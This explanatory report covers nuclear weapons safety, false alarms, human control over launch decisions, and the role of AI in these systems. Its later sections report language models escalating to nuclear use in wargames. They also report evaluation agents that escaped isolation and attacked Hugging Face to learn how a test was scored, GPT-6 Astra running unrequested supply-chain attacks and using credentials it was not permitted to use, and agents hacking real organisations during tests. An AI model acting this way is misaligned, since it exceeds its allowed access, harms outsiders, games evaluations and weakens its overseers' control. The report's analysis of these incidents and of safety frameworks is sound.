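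In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee asked three scientists, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. They praised the safety record but said the Pentagon and the Energy Department had failed to address serious problems for at least a decade.

The most worrying case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood loaded and ready on the ground. A fire or a collision on the runway might have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. Sandia had warned in 1974 that seven air-delivered weapons needed refitting or retirement, and its staff had shown officials a board of burned and crushed parts. Some defence officials reacted angrily. The Air Force removed the SRAM-A from bombers on alert only in June 1990, after senators and the *Washington Post* took up the matter.

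In the mid-1970s, officials decided that further studies were enough, partly because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. The panel rejected that reasoning and said designers should have to show that a weapon was safe. It proposed independent "red teams" to look for dangers the designers had missed. It also recommended a senior advisory committee like one Britain already had.

Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, published the same year, was more positive and called the nuclear safety record "perfect". No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but unsafe weapons and good luck could have produced the same record. By the mid-1990s even the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, said in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that weapon retirements had mostly dealt with the panel's concerns. The end of the Cold War thus led to the retirement of many unsafe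 weapons that the services had been slow to modify.

People can still bypass hardware safeguards by accident. In August 2007, the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crews believed the missiles carried no live warheads, and the weapons sat without proper guards for hours. The two-person rule didn't prevent this because everyone involved made the same mistake. A service that loses track of six warheads could also lose one to a thief, although the flight didn't show that the missiles could have exploded. The scandal contributed to a shake-up of the Air Force's leadership.

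The next year, a maintenance crew visited a missile silo in Wyoming about a faulty sensor. They found that a fire five days earlier had burned cables leading to the missile, and nobody had noticed. The warhead was undamaged.

### Failsafe reviews

The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) argues that nuclear-armed states should hold regular failsafe reviews to look for faults like these.

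The United States carried out the best-known safety review between 1990 and 1992. At Senator Sam Nunn's urging, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to examine nuclear command and control. *The Fail-Safe Review*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says the government later adopted measures the committee had identified, but doesn't name them. Nunn co-founded NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for new reviews. Two years after the committee finished, the government decided to put coded controls on submarine missiles. The committee's work may have contributed to that decision, but a separate panel had already questioned the Navy's practice in 1990.

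Congress ordered another review in its defence law for 2022, and the Biden administration promised one in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The review was to cover the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system and the sensors that warn of attack. No findings appear to be public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the review led to any repairs.

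No other nuclear-armed state is known to have carried out a comparable review. India investigated the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 and dismissed three officers, but the inquiry covered only that accident. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country because AI is entering nuclear weapons systems.

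Sharing safety designs might also help. Two studies in the 1990s favoured informal exchanges among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and Weaver suggests extending these to India and Pakistan. But a government with safer weapons might feel able to keep more of them assembled and ready to fire, which would undo some of the benefit.

### How large a share of the danger?

Some critics say accidents account for too little of the danger to justify much effort. The Los Alamos Study Group calculated that weapon safety upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other federal programmes, but it counted only the direct harm from accidents. Sandia warned in 1959 that a government might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a nuclear attack, and a war that began this way could kill millions. Participants in the 2024 survey mostly discounted this danger.

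Accidents and unauthorised use are probably not the main causes of nuclear risk. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) mentions them but mostly discusses crises and leaders' decisions. But a measure that addresses a small part of the risk can still be valuable if it removes most of that part. If accidents and unauthorised use made up 5% of the total risk, and better protections removed 80% of that, the total would fall by 4%. A diplomatic measure that removed 5% of a danger making up 80% of the risk would achieve the same reduction, but it would need a rival's agreement.

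If the share is small today, that may be partly because of the locks, the safer designs and the end of the bomber flights. The objection is therefore stronger against further upgrades to American warheads than against basic protections in countries that may lack them. Specialists at a 2012 workshop on US weapons were mostly unworried about the warheads' safety and more concerned about cyberattacks and command and control. For example, a false alarm of attack could lead a president to order a launch, and the locks would not stop it because the order would be authorized.

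## Who decides on a nuclear launch, how fast, and with what help from AI

Locks stop people who have no authority to use a nuclear weapon. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. If enemy missiles are on their way, the president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch under attack, which means firing American missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them.

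### From the first sensor report to the launch order

Russian land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The table gives an approximate timetable for a launch under attack, based on public accounts by Bruce Blair and other former officers and officials.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos in Russia. |
| 1 | American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. |
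| 2 to 5 | Warning officers in Colorado check that the sensors are working and report how sure they are that the attack is real. |
| 5 to 10 | Senior officers hold a conference call, reach the president and describe the attack and the prepared options. |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars begin to detect the warheads, which gives the officers a second source of evidence. |
| By about 20 | The president chooses an option and reads out a code from a card to prove who is giving the order. |
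| 21 to 25 | The Pentagon sends a coded order, crews check it against codes in their safes, and missiles leave American silos. |
| 30 | Russian warheads land. |

The president has about 10 minutes to hear the options and decide whether to launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land in 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps before the president had decided.

Officers at the Pentagon check that the order comes from the president, but they cannot veto it. They must refuse an illegal order, though they would find it hard to argue that one of the prepared options was illegal, because military lawyers have already reviewed them. The procedure is the same if the president decides to start a nuclear war, even though nothing then forces a decision within ten minutes.

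### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live computers. Fighters and the president's flying command post took off, the latter without President Carter. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

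On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two incoming missiles, then 200. A 46-cent chip in a communications device had failed and was putting the digit 2 where zeros belonged. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without a pattern and the sensors detected no missiles, so officers called off the alert. The fault caused another alarm three days later, while engineers were still looking for it.

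Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him would still have had to judge the warning, so it is hard to say how close the false alarm came to causing a war.

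In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian officers because its flight looked to radar crews like that of a missile from an American submarine. The crews tracked it for several minutes before they could tell that it was not heading for Russia, and President Yeltsin did not order a launch.

Each time, people had a few minutes to compare the warning with something else, such as another sensor, a longer radar track or their own idea of what an attack would look like.

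### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the warning system never misses one, and a serious false alarm happens once every five years. In 1,000 years there would be one real alarm and 200 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. The table also shows what would happen if AI cut false alarms tenfold, or if officers instead checked every alarm with a second, independent sensor that repeated only 1% of the false ones.

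| System | Real alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| One sensor, improved by AI | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 | 2 | 33% |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate why even a very good warning system is usually wrong when it reports something as rare as a nuclear attack, and why it helps to have a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults.

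An alarm is harder to dismiss in a crisis. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 during one tense month, and false alarms come at the same rate as before, an alarm from the single sensor is still more likely to be false, but it has about a 38% chance of being real.

Fewer false alarms would make a mistaken launch less likely only if leaders stayed equally sceptical of each alarm. If there were one false alarm every five years and a leader launched in response to 1% of them, a war would start by mistake about once in 500 years. If AI cut false alarms to one every 50 years, but the leader therefore trusted alarms more and launched in response to 10% of the false ones, a mistaken war would still start about once in 500 years.

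### Giving up launch under attack

A president who had ruled out launching under attack would not need to decide within ten minutes. A false alarm would become obvious when no warheads landed. If the attack was real, the United States could still retaliate, because its submarines at sea carry several hundred warheads and no country is known to be able to track the submarines reliably. William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, argued for retiring land-based missiles altogether because a false alarm could lead a president to fire them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls on all nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation.

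Defenders of the present policy say that a promise to wait would make an attack more tempting, because Russia could plan on destroying the 400 American silo missiles on the ground. It might also hope to kill the president or cut communications with the submarines before anyone gave an order. An attacker has less to gain if it thinks the silos may be empty by the time its warheads arrive.

Russia would lose far more than it gained by attacking the silos, even if the United States waited to launch. Planners usually assign two warheads to each silo, so Russia would use about 800 to destroy 400 missiles, and U.S. submarines could then destroy Russian cities. Russia also couldn't be sure that a president under attack would keep a promise to wait. The threat to communications is a more serious objection to waiting, but sturdier radio links and command posts would reduce that threat without requiring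 a launch on warning.

This reply assumes that submarines will stay hidden. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile missiles reliably would weaken confidence in retaliation and give states a reason to strike first. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. If he is right, the case for waiting could weaken. It is already weaker for countries that rely mostly on land-based missiles.

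In 2013 the Obama administration told military planners to reduce the role of launch under attack but kept the option. Congress, by contrast, has repeatedly used its annual defence laws to bar the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based missiles. These bans concern the missiles' readiness, so they don't oblige a president to fire on warning. A president would need no treaty or new law to adopt a policy of waiting, and a successor could drop it just as easily.

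### Requiring a second person's consent

President Truman kept control of nuclear weapons away from the generals, and the need for a fast response later helped to keep the decision with one person, who may be ill, drunk, irrational or wrong. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, reminded his staff that he had to be involved in any launch procedure. Neither man had the legal power to stop an order. A formal rule would replace these improvised checks.

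The proposals differ in who would have to agree. Under a bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, a president could not use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their use. They introduced it in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025, but neither house has passed it. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would certify that an order for first use was valid and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

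The main objection to requiring a second person's consent for a launch is that an enemy might exploit any delay or disagreement, or kill the second person. Allies such as Japan and South Korea might also doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. A minority of the experts surveyed in 2024 expected such a rule to raise the risk of catastrophe for reasons like these.

Supporters reply that the rule could apply only to first use. With no missiles in the air, a president would normally have time to consult, and an official already on the conference call could answer in a minute. This argument is strong for a rule involving one or two officials but weaker for one requiring a vote in Congress, which might take days and would reveal the plan. The choice of official also matters, because a president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses but not a vice president.

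A rule requiring a second person's consent to a launch would help most against a reckless president who wanted to start a nuclear war. It would help much less against a false alarm, because both people would hear the same mistaken briefing and have the same ten minutes to decide. Giving up launch under attack would help most against a false alarm and much less against a reckless president.

### What governments have promised about human control

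Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though American legislators disagree about how many people should decide. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US defence department's definition, under which a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it does not need permission to act.

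The promises cover different parts of the process:

- In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
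- In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions.

The US-Chinese statement mentions only the decision itself. AI could filter every report and draft every option without breaching it, as long as a person made the final choice. Using AI this way would be harder to reconcile with the 2022 and May 2026 texts, which also cover the information behind the decision. Section 1638 concerns what happens after the president has decided. It is also less strict than a 2023 bill by Lieu and Markey to require human control of nuclear launches by law.

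Russia told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But in 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. Israel and North Korea have made no such commitment.

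In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that command systems using AI will stay under human control and will not start a nuclear attack on their own. Assembly resolutions don't bind governments. An early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI also promised human control over nuclear use, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

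In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists met near Rome and appealed to governments to avoid a reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the appeal and proposes putting human control into practice through automated "firebreaks" in command systems that block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear use, regular reports from each military on how it uses AI, and independent audits. In his speech to the meeting, Kimball also said that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch systems. A state could make this separation alone, but rivals would have little way to check it.

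### When a machine has already filtered the information

Suppose that one AI program picks out suspicious satellite images, another combines them with radar tracks, and a third drafts the summary that an officer reads to the president. If the first program mistakes a cloud for a missile plume, the summary may report a missile launch with no sign of doubt. The system still has a human in the loop, because the president makes the decision, but the president has about ten minutes and no way to see the original image.

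Shanahan thinks this kind of hidden influence is a subtler danger than an automated launch, which governments can fairly easily forbid. Decision-makers may not know that AI shaped what they are reading, because it can enter through intelligence or conventional weapon systems that have no official role in nuclear command. People under stress also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

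In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) uses a thought experiment to ask what Petrov would have done if a modern system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Petrov doubted the warning he received because he knew the system was new and it reported only a few missiles. A program trained to combine evidence into one clear picture might have hidden both clues. Using the same software to interpret data from two sensors could also make them less independent.

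Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise of human control gives a false sense of security because it sets no limit on the risk. They propose a method used to regulate nuclear power stations. States would agree on a maximum annual chance of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million, and engineers would estimate the chance that all protections fail together.

For example, suppose an AI system reports a nonexistent threat once a year. Backup systems miss 1% of these errors, human operators miss 1% of those that remain, and leaders act on 1% of the warnings that reach them. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is ten times the ceiling. If the operators see only data the AI has filtered, and so miss half of the errors instead of 1%, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000.

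The calculation shows why a person with independent information is far more useful than one without it, but it doesn't show that anyone could measure these probabilities. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that states may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful, because it would show how little a simple promise guarantees.

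### The case for AI in warning and communications

Military officers mostly want AI for more routine jobs. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel at which Major General Ty Neuman described using it to route orders. Some communication links might be broken or compromised in a war, and AI could find the fastest secure path more quickly than an operator. Another officer suggested using AI to predict equipment failures before they interrupt the system. Both uses could make retaliation more dependable, which would reduce the pressure to launch early.

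General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted to be able to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. This could leave the president more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster decision. A participant in the 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. Faster staff work therefore helps only if the procedure reserves the time saved for the person deciding.

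The roundtable's participants also thought AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data, although using it to combine early-warning data might increase the risk of error. One policy option that the Federation of American Scientists put forward for discussion is a separate testing programme for AI in nuclear systems, which would include tests of how well people and machines work together. It is unclear how far nuclear systems already use AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but the roundtable's participants said five months later that it was already in some components. In March 2026 the new head of Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data.

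Robert Peters makes a bolder proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He wants AI models to estimate how an enemy would react to a strike. In his example, a model estimates a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. Commanders would treat the figures as one input among several, and people would still choose the targets.

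Peters argues that if AI predicts an enemy's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to establish that AI does predict them better, because no war between two nuclear-armed states has ever gone nuclear, so there are no outcomes to check a predicted probability like 10% against. A commander could easily mistake that estimate for a measurement.

### Language models in nuclear wargames

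Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, behave in simulated conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the simulation began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

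In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ. In 95% of the games, at least one side made a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one short of an all-out attack on the other's homeland. The table shows how often each model went that far or further.

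| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the three cases in the last column, only Gemini's was deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes making an action more extreme than the player had chosen. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

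The rules rewarded escalation, since whichever side took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Escalating also put no real lives at risk. The models read descriptions of risk-taking leaders and scenarios warning that an opportunity might not return. Payne did not have people play under the same rules, so the 95% can't show that models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all of his findings.

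*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, gave a different impression. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, which had to recommend a course of action to a government. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a small chance of a nuclear strike at each choice adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, the rival's moves and the models.

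Inconsistent answers may matter more than the averages to anyone who wants to use such models as advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference could reflect the two countries' real policies.

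The wording of a prompt also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only the language of the prompt changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the researchers framed the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when a military user phrases the request differently.

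None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real command centre, where officers would use specially configured systems and could reject the advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results are still evidence against relying on a single answer from a model, and against using a tool like the one Peters proposes until somebody has shown that it gives stable estimates.

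### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. As Getto recounts, the department then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and its rival OpenAI quickly announced an agreement with the department.

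Anthropic and the Pentagon both supported human control of nuclear launches, but their quarrel did touch on missile defence. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the Pentagon side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

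The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that officers with minutes to act can't wait for a supplier's permission. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and a developer may know its product's faults better than the customer does. Participants in the February roundtable had suggested that AI companies voluntarily refuse to let their models have launch authority. The dispute shows that such a refusal would give little protection by itself, since the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor. Kimball prefers national laws and binding agreements between states, because policies change with each administration and he doesn't trust companies that profit from AI to restrain its use.

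## Danger thresholds, pre-release tests and pauses at AI companies

The companies that build frontier AI models have published rules for restraining themselves. These rules list dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and set out what the company must do once a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In September 2026, OpenAI announced for the first time that one of its models had reached the highest level in its policy, and it released the model two days later.

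### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. It works as a chain of steps:

1. The company sets danger thresholds in advance. The two main ones for cybersecurity are "High" and "Critical".
2. Staff and outside testers measure what a new model can do. They often switch off its protections, so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability.
3. The company decides which threshold the model has reached.
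4. The threshold determines what protections the model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model must have enough protection before release. A Critical model must also have it during development, even if the company never plans to release it.
5. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

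OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

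Reaching Critical doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop if its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides what is sufficient. The Pentagon's 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions, by contrast, were numerical. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging at AI developers often depart from established risk management, in which an organisation first settles how much risk is acceptable. The companies have reason to base their thresholds on capability instead, because testers can measure whether a model can break into a browser, but nobody can reliably calculate the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster.

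### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra went through the whole chain in less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. |
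| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run. |
| 1 September | OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra with limits on its cyber abilities. |
| 28 September | The UK AI Security Institute published worrying results from a test of a pre-release version. |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. The experts were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version.

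Several outside organisations also tested the model. The security company Irregular examined its cyber abilities, and the nonprofit SecureBio examined its knowledge of biology and its refusals. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

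| Test | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | Irregular | 86 of 226 solved | 34 of 226 solved |
| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Refusing harmful biology requests | SecureBio | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Refusing cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | OpenAI | 91.5% | 59% |
| Trying to cheat when given a tempting opportunity | OpenAI | 0% | 56% |

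Astra was therefore more dangerous than Sol in the wrong hands but, in these tests, better behaved. OpenAI still needs other protections, because a refusal rate of 91.5% lets some disguised requests through. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it can suspend accounts.

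Not all the evidence supported the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used the lack of successful attacks to argue for the lower rating, but it chose the higher one. This is some evidence that the company did not simply pick the most convenient rating, although calling a model exceptionally capable is also good publicity.

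The Safety Advisory Group then advised that the protections were good enough for a public launch, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. Neither the outside testers nor any government had to approve the release.

The main limit was on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says they would go first to a small group of testers and later to defenders accepted into the Daybreak Blue scheme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was asked to build working demonstrations of security flaws, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

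Limits like these also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the protections might stop harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Hugging Face had already had this problem after OpenAI's agents attacked its systems in July. It tried to analyse the attack with American models, ran into their restrictions and switched to a Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

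### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, usually by agreement with their developers. In a simulated environment, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task that did not call for a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra carried out such attacks anyway, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

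In OpenAI's test for cheating, by contrast, Astra had made no attempts and Sol had made many. The company had built that test after the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which the attack happened. It had also concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations like that attack but not everywhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

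OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with each model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra (about one per 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol. Astra probably behaved better than Sol in ordinary office work, but its flagged cases included reading private messages with a credential it did not have permission to use, and it searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

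AISI had switched off the programs that normally block cyber misuse, so the 29.2% figure measures what Astra tends to do without them, not how often the public version attacks anyone. That tendency matters if a protection fails. AISI published the result 25 days after the release. It had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known about the problem earlier, but AISI had no power to delay the launch.

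### When the test itself did the damage

Before July 2026, danger thresholds mostly addressed what would happen after a model's release. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were still in an OpenAI evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

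OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The company later concluded that the protections on its public products would have prevented the attack, but these were not in use where the agents were working.

The thresholds didn't help either, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical and the framework's strictest rules for development therefore did not apply. The company had treated a public release as more dangerous than a test, although a test for hacking ability gives a capable model a reason to hack.

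Other companies soon disclosed similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed another case in September. Google and Meta have also reported test incidents.

On 4 August, AISI disclosed an incident in its own model testing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* describes a challenge that the institute ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of them, and the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would work under conditions like a human attacker's. Axios'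 *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed similar behaviour the same day.

These incidents did limited damage compared with the catastrophes the thresholds are meant to prevent, but they are strong evidence that a company can follow its own procedure and still harm outsiders before it decides whether to release a model. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

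### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

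OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. It now aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify its own agents. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which suggests that it is putting the change into practice.

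It is unclear how much of this the danger thresholds caused. OpenAI paused training because of an accident, and would probably have done something similar without a written framework. The threshold had a clearer effect on 7 August. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and tests, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new rules. But the accident must have made staff more willing to apply the framework strictly, so the two causes are hard to separate even here.

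Anthropic also paused some of its work, announcing on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

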